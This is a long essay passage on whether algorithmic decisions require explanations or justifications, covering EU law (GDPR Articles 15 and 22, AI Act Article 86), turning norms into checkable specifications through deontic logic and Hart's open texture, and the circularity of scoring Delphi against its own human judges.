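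Tajouri and colleagues conclude from their definitions that a justification may appeal to a norm that played no part in the design, as long as the outcome fits it. This ought to worry anyone who wants justifications to replace explanations, because an explanation that refers to a norm has to report norms the designers actually followed. A justification may also persuade more people if the norm it appeals to is popular. In their example, a company rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires locally to support the local economy, but it may really be using addresses to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas.

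For a checker, only the correctness of a justification matters, and acceptance is also a poor measure of that. France assigns university places through a national platform, Parcoursup, whose designers defend it as fully compliant with the law. According to Tajouri and colleagues, rejected applicants mostly don't dispute its legality but believe that a good student deserves the course of her choice, which a legal argument does not address. Regional commissions receive around 23,000 appeals a year. The legal justification could be correct and still fail to convince applicants, just as people could believe the company's story about the local economy even if it were false.

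### What people need in order to stand up for themselves

The strongest case for explanation starts from how people use explanations. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose protagonist is prosecuted without learning the charge or the rules. Vredenburgh treats a constraint on decision-makers as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes a tolerable burden.

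She has in mind an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as a welfare system.

Vredenburgh then identifies two kinds of explanation that these activities require. People who want to influence a rule, or to contest its application, need a "rule-based normative explanation", which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. People who want to plan need a "rule-based causal explanation", which gives the rule and what generally helps people to satisfy it. For Nadia, the normative explanation would be the 35% limit and the bank's reasons for thinking that borrowers above it get into trouble. The causal explanation would describe what usually brings people below the limit. Neither explanation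 describes how the network produced her refusal.

Much of what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation is justification by the definitions at the start of this section, so her dispute with Babic and colleagues is partly about words. They still differ in substance because she requires explanations to be true. An explanation in terms of rules may be simplified, but a false one is useless or harmful to the person who relies on it. The loan officer's letter does not meet this requirement because the network never applied the 35% limit.

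She also thinks that holding decision-makers to account rarely requires knowing their motivating reasons. Her example is an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken debt notices without knowing more about how the system had handled their own cases.

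Evidence of wrongdoing is often not enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skill jobs after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a parent and wouldn't know what "red" meant. They need someone to tell them what the score is supposed to measure and why the employer thinks it is relevant. For the same reason, Vredenburgh wants people to have access to free experts and advocates.

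This is a good argument about the people affected by decisions, but it doesn't apply to everyone who checks compliance. A regulator with statisticians can use evidence that would mean nothing to Behm.

### Whether the explanations can be had

A right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation cannot be given. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that there are good reasons to want explanations, such as judging fairness and protecting people's autonomy. She argues that these reasons call for information about difference makers, the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. She thinks this information is difficult and perhaps impossible to extract from opaque systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

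"Impossible" seems too strong for the simplest difference makers. Anyone who can query the bank's model can change one entry in Nadia's file and see whether the answer changes. It is much harder to find factors that mean something to her, or to establish what the model does across thousands of files.

Vredenburgh answers the problem of cost by arguing that decision-makers owe only a high-level description of the rules, which they ought to know anyway, and that the detail can vary with the stakes. This works if a simple rule describes the system at least roughly. If no simple rule describes a network, she accepts that the difficulty of explaining it counts against using it where the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements. In those cases, the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply.

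### Legitimate power

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar makes a different argument, which would apply even if no one asked for an explanation. Automated systems give some people power over many others, and good results alone do not make power permissible. In his view, those who hold it must also use it by proper procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to use it (authority), unless a task is morally important enough to override these demands.

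Lazar then argues that legitimacy and authority depend on publicity, meaning that the community must be able to determine whether both are present. Suppose a town picks 1,000 litter constables by a secret lottery, tells only the winners and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter but can't prove he was appointed. Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey, even though the town did choose him. He infers from the publicity requirement that officials have a duty to explain, because the community can't judge how they use their power unless they can say how they reached their decisions and who authorised them to do so.

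Lazar argues that a "mere justification" is not enough, because it shows that a decision was permissible but not how the decision-makers reached it or whether they had the right to make it. He adds that the community may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified, which is when there is no sound justification to give.

He also replies to examples like paracetamol. Patients can reasonably accept a treatment that nobody fully understands because trials measure its effects, there are good grounds to trust doctors in a working health system, and doctor and patient want the same thing. These conditions often do not hold elsewhere. A bank, for instance, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and its interests differ from Nadia's.

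The duty to explain is less burdensome than it sounds. The powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, so they only need to be able to provide them on demand, and can often explain a whole system at once. If a public explanation would help people game a system, the powerful can explain it confidentially to the community's representatives.

Much of what publicity requires is evidence of compliance rather than explanation in the narrow sense. Lazar wants to know which rules a system applies, what data trained it, whether it treats like cases alike, whether small changes in the input overturn its decisions, and who authorised it. Some of these questions are about what produced a decision. But pairs of test cases can show whether two similar applicants get the same answer, and an appointment record can show who had authority. His argument supports explanation most directly where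 legitimacy depends on the grounds of a decision, and he insists on such cases himself when he says that the powerful should make the right decision for the right reasons.

### Decisions that need no explanation

Even a good argument for explanation doesn't show that every learned system must be explainable. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation comes from a particular decision and the harm it could do, whatever made the decision, so he thinks the usual principle is wrong to place the requirement on the system. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts to dance, and it would be absurd to require that children in general be explainable.

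On Robbins's argument, opaque systems are acceptable for many purposes. One of his examples is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins says it cannot cause harm because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than without the system. That assumes operators never become less alert when the system raises no alarm, which seems optimistic. The accuracy figures are still a better guide to whether to use it than an account of its internal reasons would be.

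For decisions that do need explaining, he argues that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they could write the rule by hand and would not need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people can know the acceptable considerations without knowing their weights. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admission test, and use a learned model to find the combination that best picks out talented students. The reply seems right, but his objection still holds where the law fixes both the conditions and how they combine. In the hospital-visit benefit, for example, learning adds little except speed.

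Babic and colleagues present their view as a way of doing what Robbins asks for, which is to account for the decision instead of the decision-maker. But Robbins wants an explanation to give the considerations that actually contributed to the decision. He imagines an algorithm that flags a man as dangerous because of his race. The man is dangerous, so the label is correct, but Robbins still thinks a judge must learn that the algorithm relied on race so that she can reject its decision. A separate argument that the man is dangerous would not give her that information.

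His principle is also limited in the other direction, because a norm about rates, such as a cap on the gap between men's and women's refusal rates, does not apply to any single decision.

### What a justification written afterwards can show

The loan officer wrote her letter after the network had decided, using only Nadia's file, the refusal and the bank's policy. She could have written the same letter if any other system had refused the same file. Even if the letter is honest, well argued and correct, it therefore adds no evidence about how the network decided beyond the file and the refusal. A checker cannot use it to tell whether a system ignores sex or counts it.

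A large set of justified decisions can give some evidence about whether a bank ignores sex. Suppose, with invented figures, that the policy would support 90% of refusals at a bank that ignores sex and 60% at a bank that counts it. If an auditor draws 20 refusals at random from one of these banks and the policy supports them all, the odds that this bank ignores sex rise by a factor of (0.9/0.6)²⁰, or about 3,300. But this evidence comes from the decisions and the strictness of the policy, so the auditor could have had it without any letters. If the policy were loose enough to support almost any refusal, both percentages would approach 100 and the factor would approach 1.

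Discretion makes matters worse. Nadia's bank may use its judgement on anyone at or below 35%. Suppose it refuses women at 32% and lends to men at 33%. It can truthfully write to each woman that 32% is high and that the policy permits a refusal. The pattern appears only when someone compares these letters with the files of the men who got loans.

Babic and colleagues would point to the courts. An American appeal judge reviews the reasons the trial judge gave and does not ask whether something else influenced her, such as sympathy for the police from her time as a prosecutor. They concede an exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. This exception is significant because a rule against bribery is a norm about the grounds of a decision, and a well-reasoned opinion is no defence against a breach of it. The comparison is also loose because a trial judge gives reasons for her own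 decision, while the loan officer gives reasons for the network's.

The officer could change that by taking part in the decision. If she reads the file before the bank answers Nadia, checks the refusal against the policy and overturns it when the policy doesn't support it, the 35% limit helps produce the final decision. An auditor could test whether this happens by planting some indefensible refusals among her cases and counting how many she overturns. Even a conscientious officer would not remove the network's influence if she saw only the refusals and never the approvals.

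None of this is a problem for norms about outputs. Pointing out that the policy requires a refusal at 38% shows that Nadia's refusal complied with the limit, no matter who points it out, when, or why. For these norms, Babic and colleagues are right that a justification doesn't need an explanation, though it covers only the decision it is about, not the next applicant's.

Their own kidney example includes a norm of the other type. They suggest that society may want a patient's race never to be used in the calculation, whatever the consequences. A list of normative reasons for giving a patient place 57 cannot show that his race was not used.

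### What EU law asks for

Most of the legal argument has concerned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. Gillis and Simons thought it did, if the articles are read with the regulation's preamble and official guidance. Other scholars replied that the preamble is not binding.

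In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract at €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company pleads trade secrecy, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

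Article 15 thus requires explanation. A letter citing a limit that the system never used would not satisfy the words "actually applied", even if the limit was a good reason. The Court did not require the company to argue that its principles were good.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision. The article itself requires neither an explanation nor evidence of compliance. It doesn't explicitly require a justification either, but the right to contest a decision puts pressure on the company to justify it.

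Tajouri and colleagues object that the regulation covers only fully automated decisions, which are rare in practice. The Court interpreted it more broadly in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, treating the calculation of a credit score as itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the organisation that controls the data responsible for demonstrating that it follows the regulation's basic principles, which include lawfulness and fairness. This is closer to what Gillis and Simons want than anything in the articles on explanation, since a regulator can ask for the evidence without waiting for a complaint.

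Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds another right to explanation. When an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk systems, she can demand a clear account of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits, so Article 86 would cover both Nadia's loan and the hospital-visit benefit. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

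Article 86, too, requires explanation. "Main elements" might extend to the bank's reasons for its policy, but the article does not require the bank to show that those reasons are good. Tajouri and colleagues note that the AI Act mentions accountability but never describes any duty as a duty to justify. The Act's requirements for evidence of compliance are in the chapter on high-risk systems, which requires risk management and technical documentation.

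Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter but relies on the high-risk chapter for its definition of a high-risk system. If that definition were delayed, a refused borrower might not be able to rely on Article 86 in the meantime, though her right under Article 15 would be unaffected.

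## Turning a norm into a requirement that can be checked

An auditor can check Nadia's refusal against the bank's 35% debt limit with simple arithmetic. The GDPR's fairness requirement gives no number to compare with her file, so someone has to decide what would make her refusal unfair before an auditor can check whether it was.

A specification is a norm restated precisely enough that a checker can judge whether a case satisfies or violates it. The definition of output compliance implicitly relied on one, because it assumed a set *N(x)* of permitted decisions for every case. In practice, every check uses a specification, even if the checker never writes it down. An auditor who reads a case file and calls the refusal unfair has applied some standard, and a second auditor may apply a different one.

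Even a speed limit has to be interpreted before a program can check it. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to count the speeding violations in the same hour-long drive. The researchers, quoted on Slashdot, explain that the programmers had to choose whether to count each reading above the limit as a separate offence or a whole run of such readings as one. If the sensor took a reading every second, ten minutes of speeding would count as either 600 offences or one.

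A specification can also permit things the norm was meant to prevent. Germany's competition authority investigated Lufthansa after the airline's pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% when its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt. The authority cleared Lufthansa, partly because the price range for each tier of seats was comparable to previous years'. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a company could make "comparable" checkable by requiring that a tier's price range differ by no more than 30% from its average on the same route and day over the previous five years.

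This requirement is easy to test, but it is not quite what the authority cared about. A 40% price cut violates it, although the complaint was about price rises. An airline that has charged €100 for five years could also set its price each year at 30% above the average of the previous five years. It would charge €130 in the first year and about €176 in the fifth without violating the requirement.

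### The Glass-Box method

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to turn a moral value into something a checker can observe without looking inside the model. The "glass box" is a set of limits on the system's inputs and outputs. Building and using it takes three steps.

1. People translate the value into norms, using statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, when a customer applies for a mortgage, revealing only the personal information that the tax agency already has could count as respecting her privacy.
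2. They translate each norm into requirements on inputs and outputs. In the privacy example, the system may receive only the types of data that the tax agency holds. Each requirement stays linked to the norm it serves, so that a reader can trace it back to the value.
3. A checker observes whether the system meets the requirements, by formal verification, by simulation or by monitoring it in use.

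The statement includes the context because the same act can count as different things in different contexts. Passing a borrower's tax file to a bank may respect her privacy, but passing it to her landlord probably doesn't.

Limits on inputs can settle some questions about the grounds for a decision that outputs cannot. If the form for the hospital-visit benefit has no entry for sex, the system cannot use that entry as system B did, though it might still infer sex from a first name. But Bench-Capon's original benefit needs the entry for its age test, and a limit on inputs cannot express the rule that sex may affect only that test.

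Aler Tubella and colleagues write that a system that meets all the requirements is guaranteed to adhere to the value, but this depends on the counts-as statements being right. If one of them wrongly counts revealing a tax file as respecting privacy, a system can meet every requirement and still violate privacy.

### Three readings of a fair mortgage

Their main example is a mortgage decision system that is supposed to be fair. They find at least three readings of "fair", which lead to different norms and need different evidence.

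| Fairness between | Norm | What a checker has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and customer | Lend if the loan is below 70% of what the property would fetch in a forced sale; lend if the payments are below 30% of expected income | Each decision with its own file |
| One customer and another | Give the same decision to customers in the same five-year age bracket if their incomes differ by at most $100 a month and their loans by at most $5,000 | Pairs of files |
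| Customers at different times | Do not change policy drastically without warning | Decisions from different dates, and the bank's announcements |

The authors offer these norms as illustrations and do not defend the numbers. Working through them shows how much a specification can hide.

The first row contains two norms, and somebody has to decide how they combine. As worded, meeting either one entitles a customer to a loan, so the bank would have to lend to a customer with no income who wants to borrow 60% of the property's value. If the bank requires both conditions, she has no claim to a loan. The 30% norm forbids the bank to refuse people below 30% but allows it to lend above that, for instance to a rich customer who could easily spare 40%.

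Suppose Omar and Lena, both 37, want the same loan, with payments of $1,195 a month. Omar earns $4,000 a month, so his payments are 29.9% of his income and the bank must lend to him. Lena earns $3,950, so hers are 30.3% and the 30% norm lets the bank refuse. But the second reading requires the same decision for both, because their incomes differ by only $50. A bank that accepts both readings must therefore lend to Lena too.

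A customer who earns $3,850 is similar to Lena and must get the same decision, and so must one who earns $3,750, and so on down to no income. The same argument applies to loan amounts in steps of $5,000. Checked against every possible applicant, the norm therefore allows only one decision for a whole age bracket, whatever people earn and however much they want to borrow. A log of real applications may have gaps that break this chain of similar customers, so a sensible bank could pass the check on its log and fail it on invented cases. One way to repair the norm would be to limit how much a customer's risk score may change with income, instead of requiring identical decisions.

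Aler Tubella and colleagues say that biases come in through the definition of similar customers. A bank that compares expected income over the next ten years will favour tenured staff over people on temporary contracts, while one that looks only at next year may treat them alike. The researchers also consider it inefficient to compare each decision with all earlier ones. Ten thousand applications make about 50 million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly, so the harder problem is deciding which pairs are similar.

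Values can also conflict. A couple whose payments are 28% of their income are expecting a child and plan to work part-time. This will cut their income to 75% of its present level and raise the share to about 37%. The bank could argue that fairness requires the couple to disclose their plans, and the couple could answer that the plans are private. Under the tax-agency norm, the couple would not have to disclose them, because they are not in the couple's tax file.

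A requirement can also go out of date. A norm that caps the mortgage rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate allows up to 6% when the central bank's rate is 4%, but 0% when that rate falls to zero.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

People who want a computer to do the checking usually write norms in a formal language. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional definitions, which start from obligation. If *p* is a statement such as "the agency refuses the claim", and O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, then

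- *p* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory: P*p* = ¬O¬*p*;
- *p* is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory: F*p* = O¬*p*.

O*p* ("*p* is obligatory") can be true when *p* is false, in which case the obligation is violated. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, also rules out conflicting duties, so *p* and not-*p* cannot both be obligatory.

The simplest automatic check takes rules of the form "if A, then B is obligatory" and reports a violation whenever A is true and B is false. This works for the rule that the agency must refuse anyone with capital above £3,000. The check gives wrong results when a rule has exceptions, and when one duty arises only because somebody has broken another.

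### Exceptions

Australian telephone companies must follow a consumer code under which they may not close a customer's complaint unless, among other exceptions, the customer consents. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use this code to test whether language models can translate law into logic. In their notation, with labels added, the prohibition and one exception are:

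- *r*₁: complaint(X) ⇒ [O] ¬closeComplaint(X)
- *r*₂: complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
- *r*₂ > *r*₁

The last line means that *r*₂ overrides *r*₁ when they conflict. The simple check applies only *r*₁, so it reports every closed complaint as a violation, even those that customers agreed to close. Standard deontic logic doesn't solve this if both rules are ordinary if-then statements, because together they imply that closing a complaint with the customer's consent is both forbidden and permitted.

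Defeasible logic, which Horner and colleagues use, treats rules as arguments that other rules can defeat. To establish that the company must keep a complaint open, a program first finds a rule that supports this conclusion and applies to the case. It then has to show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is defeated by a stronger rule. The prohibition therefore stands unless there is consent, in which case *r*₂ applies and defeats it.

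A programmer could instead write the exception into the prohibition: if there is a complaint and no consent, do not close the complaint. This works for one exception, but the clause has four, and every later amendment would require rewriting the prohibition.

Small mistakes in such translations have large effects. One incomplete formalisation that Horner and colleagues discuss included all four permissions but omitted the prohibition. A checker using it would never find a violation, since nothing would be forbidden. An early version of their instructions led a model to turn the permission in *r*₂ into an obligation. A checker would then report a violation if a company kept a complaint open after the customer had agreed to close it. Horner and colleagues also cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced human coder translates only four or five pages of law a day.

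### Duties that arise from a violation

Many rules tell people what to do after they have broken another rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* mentions library fines and apologies for broken promises. Suppose that a benefits agency must pay an entitled claimant within 30 days, and must add interest if it pays late. Let *p* stand for "the agency pays on time" and *i* for "the agency adds interest". The natural translation into standard deontic logic is:

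1. O*p* (the agency ought to pay on time)
2. O(*p* → ¬*i*) (it ought to be that if the agency pays on time, it adds no interest)
3. ¬*p* → O*i* (if it does not pay on time, it ought to add interest)
4. ¬*p* (it does not pay on time)

These four statements describe an ordinary late payment, but lines 1 and 2 imply that the agency ought not to add interest (O¬*i*), while lines 3 and 4 imply that it ought to (O*i*). A program that derives duties this way will report a violation whether or not the agency adds interest. The logician Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle with this structure in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it with showing that deontic logic needed more than the standard system.

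Most repairs give conditional duties their own logical form. O(*i* | ¬*p*) means that adding interest is obligatory given that the agency pays late. On one account, this formula is true if the agency adds interest in the best outcomes in which it pays late. The best outcome overall is payment on time without interest, and late payment with interest is better than late payment without it. The two duties no longer contradict each other, because the duty to add no interest comes from comparing outcomes in which the agency pays on time, and the duty to add it comes from comparing outcomes in which the agency pays late.

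Logicians disagree about when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. A person who is going to commit a murder but could still avoid it does not acquire a duty to commit it gently, even though a gentle murder would be less bad than a cruel one. A common answer is that the duty becomes actual only when its condition is settled, meaning that it can no longer be avoided. A checker who reviews finished cases can usually establish this easily, because the agency can no longer pay on time once the thirty days are over. She should record one violation if the agency paid late with interest and two if it paid late without interest.

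*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) discusses an example that combines both difficulties. A cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. In one version, cottages by the sea may have a fence. A white fence inland violates the duty to have no fence but meets the duty to make it white, while the same fence by the sea violates neither. To tell these cases apart, a checker has to know whether the cottage is by the sea as well as what the fence looks like.

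*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids Chisholm's contradiction by treating norms as constraints that other considerations can preempt, and notes that people have proposed many complex solutions over 50 years. Engineers can check compliance even if logicians haven't agreed on a solution, as long as the specification states what follows from each violation. Deontic formulas can also constrain a system as it learns, as in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025).

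### No vehicles in the park

A formula specifies how rules combine but not what their words cover. In a lecture published in 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature open texture. According to Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, the idea goes back to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. The title of Bench-Capon's paper on the hospital-visit benefit uses the term in the same sense.

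On Hart's view, a specification of "vehicle" could be reliable for the core but would need a decision for each kind of case in the penumbra. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) denied that even the core is settled. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He thought nobody could answer without asking what the rule is for. A noisy car seems easy only because it would be excluded whether the purpose was quiet or safety.

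Fuller's second example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A program that applied the word "sleep" literally would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket. Fuller suggests that a judge who did the reverse might still be faithful to the law.

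If Hart is right, a specification can be correct for most ordinary cases, and the checker can leave doubtful cases for a person to decide. If Fuller is right, any specification can fail on an unusual case, even after working for years. For simple rules, Hart's view seems good enough in practice because cases like the war memorial are rare, though a test made up of ordinary cases would still miss them.

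*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how wide the penumbra is for norms that developers write for AI systems. The study took 56 rules from the constitutions that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and used five language models to judge whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

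He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If a share *q* of the judges finds that a response complies, it is

*D* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

The disagreement score is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. For the five rules with the most disagreement, the researchers then told the judges how to interpret the rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest without such instructions. Rewriting ambiguous rules also reduced it.

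The judges were fairly small open models, so some of their disagreement may come from mistakes rather than ambiguity in the rules. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, since all five judges would agree about the sleeping passenger if told to read "sleep" literally.

### How many obligations a single response can test

A norm can be clear without applying to anything the system does. To measure how often this happens, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven public documents. Language models from three companies classified each obligation by whether one reply or one tool call (an action such as looking something up in a database) is enough for an AI assistant to meet or break it. A majority of the models classified 489 obligations (48.8%) as meeting this test, and all three agreed on only 309.

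| Type of document | Obligations | Share that binds an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' specifications for their own models | 572 | 68.0% |
| AI transparency laws | 62 | 32.3% |
| Conduct rules for financial firms | 181 | 25.4% |
| Analytical guidance | 163 | 16.0% |

The other 25 obligations come from an acceptable-use policy. The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of documents, because the OpenAI and Anthropic specifications supply about four-fifths of the 489. In the other documents, the share is only about 23%.

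Rhodes and Singer's explanation is that regulation binds firms, even when it governs what a system says. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. This is a duty about design, even though it results in a sentence on a screen. Rhodes and Singer predicted that 60–90% of the obligations in Article 50 would pass their test, but only 39.3% did.

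They also asked a human expert to judge 60 obligations without knowing how the models had voted. The expert agreed with 17 of the 18 that the models had accepted from developers' specifications, but with only two of four from analytical guidance. The expert would also have accepted ten of 18 that the models had rejected from developers' specifications. Correcting for these errors raises the figure for developers' specifications to 82% and lowers the figure for guidance to 8%. The samples are too small for these percentages to be precise, but the gap is probably real.

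Extraction also lost some exceptions. The extracted rule was faithful to its source in 53 of the 56 cases the expert could compare, but the expert noted that some of those 53 had dropped a qualification. One prohibition had lost its exemption for cases where obeying it would enable a more severe harm. A system that correctly used the exemption would count as violating the rule, which inflates the violation rates in Rhodes and Singer's compliance scores.

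They conclude that vendors, not regulators, write the documents that govern AI behaviour. That conclusion is too strong for systems that make decisions about people. The conditions for the hospital-visit benefit bind the agency rather than its software, but anyone with a claimant's file can check a single decision against them. Whether a firm has met a duty can also show in its system's outputs. If a chatbot never tells anyone that it is an AI, and nothing else on the screen does, its provider has probably failed its design duty. The count also leaves out norms that take many outputs to test, such as a limit on the gap between men's and women's refusal rates. The low figures for regulation better support the conclusion that checkers will often need a firm's records as well as its system's responses.

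### Who decides what counts

A critic can object that specifying a norm precisely doesn't resolve moral disagreement, because people will then disagree about how to translate the norm. Everyone at the bank may agree that mortgages should be fair, but they will disagree about whether fairness means lending to anyone who can afford it or treating similar people alike, and then about whether a difference of $100 a month makes people dissimilar. A programmer or a company lawyer may end up settling these questions. He and colleagues point out that vague wording helps legislators agree, because each can read a preferred meaning into the text. Whoever writes the specification has to choose one of those meanings, which may undo the compromise.

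Aler Tubella and colleagues reply that the method makes the choice of interpretation explicit. People who can read the counts-as statements know what the bank means by "fair", can object to it, and can have the same system checked against another interpretation. This gives them more than a bank's promise of fairness would. But people can read a rule without understanding its consequences. Most people who read the rule about similar customers would not notice that it requires the same decision for everyone in an age bracket.

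Publishing the choice also does little for people who cannot change it. In their paper on contested decisions, Aler Tubella and colleagues want companies to negotiate specifications with their own staff and, where possible, with users and regulators. They add that once a regulator has accepted a specification, showing that the system met it should be enough to dismiss a complaint. That would make checks quick and predictable, but a passenger could not challenge the airline that reaches €176 in five years unless she could reopen the specification.

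The objection is not decisive, because a network trained on loan officers' past decisions also relies on some standard of who counts as similar, and nobody has written that standard down. If the officers tended to favour tenured staff, the network may well do the same, and a customer on a temporary contract would have no written rule to dispute. Where people disagree about the right reading, a checker can test the system against each rival specification and publish all the results. If the system passes every one, the disagreement doesn't affect the verdict. If it passes only some, the people choosing between the readings can at least see which customers' decisions depend on the choice.

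## Norms known only from judged cases

When a system learns from verdicts and nobody has written down the rule behind them, a checker can only compare the system's outputs with what people have decided or would decide. If the rule were written down, even a word as vague as "fair" would give people something to argue about and make precise.

### Delphi and its judges

Delphi, the language model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements, was such a system. Jiang and colleagues based its design on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to show many people many moral situations and look for patterns in their judgements. They preferred this to programming in moral principles, partly because it left less room for their own values. Delphi learned some fine distinctions, classing killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

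The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, though it called $15 billion wasteful. The website added a disclaimer within days. The critics had good reason to complain, but they were comparing Delphi's answers with their own moral judgements and could not point to a rule it had broken.

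Critics questioned the labels too. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) notes that the collection mixes moral judgements with other kinds. For example, Delphi answered that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad, which is medical advice, and that "you shouldn't" drink coffee if you are Mormon, which is a religious rule. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone could tell whether the situations represent those that call for moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues later defended the broad mix by citing moral psychology research that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. Even so, Delphi's agreement with its judges includes agreement on medical questions such as allergies.

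### The circularity argument

The argument against treating Delphi's 92.8% agreement with its judges as evidence of compliance runs as follows.

1. Nobody has stated the norm apart from the judged cases, so a checker learns what it requires only from the labels.
2. The usual test sets some labelled cases aside before training and counts how often the system's outputs match their labels.
3. The same people, or people like them, labelled the training cases and the cases set aside.
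4. A high score therefore shows that the system imitates these judges on new cases.
5. The judges may have violated the norm themselves.
6. The score therefore cannot show that the system complies with the norm.

The problem is worst when the judges' mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of claims, always from the same kind of claimant. If systems are scored against the caseworkers' decisions, a system that copies them perfectly scores 100%, while one that decides every claim correctly scores 95%. For the hospital-visit benefit, the six written conditions would expose such mistakes, but here there are no written conditions.

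The argument assumes that the judges' labels do not define the norm, since otherwise the judges could not have violated it. This is plausible for Delphi, because a crowdworker who calls an action rude does not make it rude. It is less plausible for a system that learns from the decisions of a country's highest court, because those decisions are part of the law and bind lower courts even if they were mistaken, at least until they are overruled.

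Some researchers distinguish human judgements from moral truth. Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict judgements, not to prescribe a "moral truth". *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tests whether social pressure moves language models towards or away from the labels of ETHICS, a set of moral test questions, and expressly does not treat those labels as objective moral truth. But Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of curated scenarios.

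A system can also differ from people even when it matches the majority. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models agree closely with people's average preferences in the Moral Machine study, but give almost deterministic answers where people's answers are more graded.

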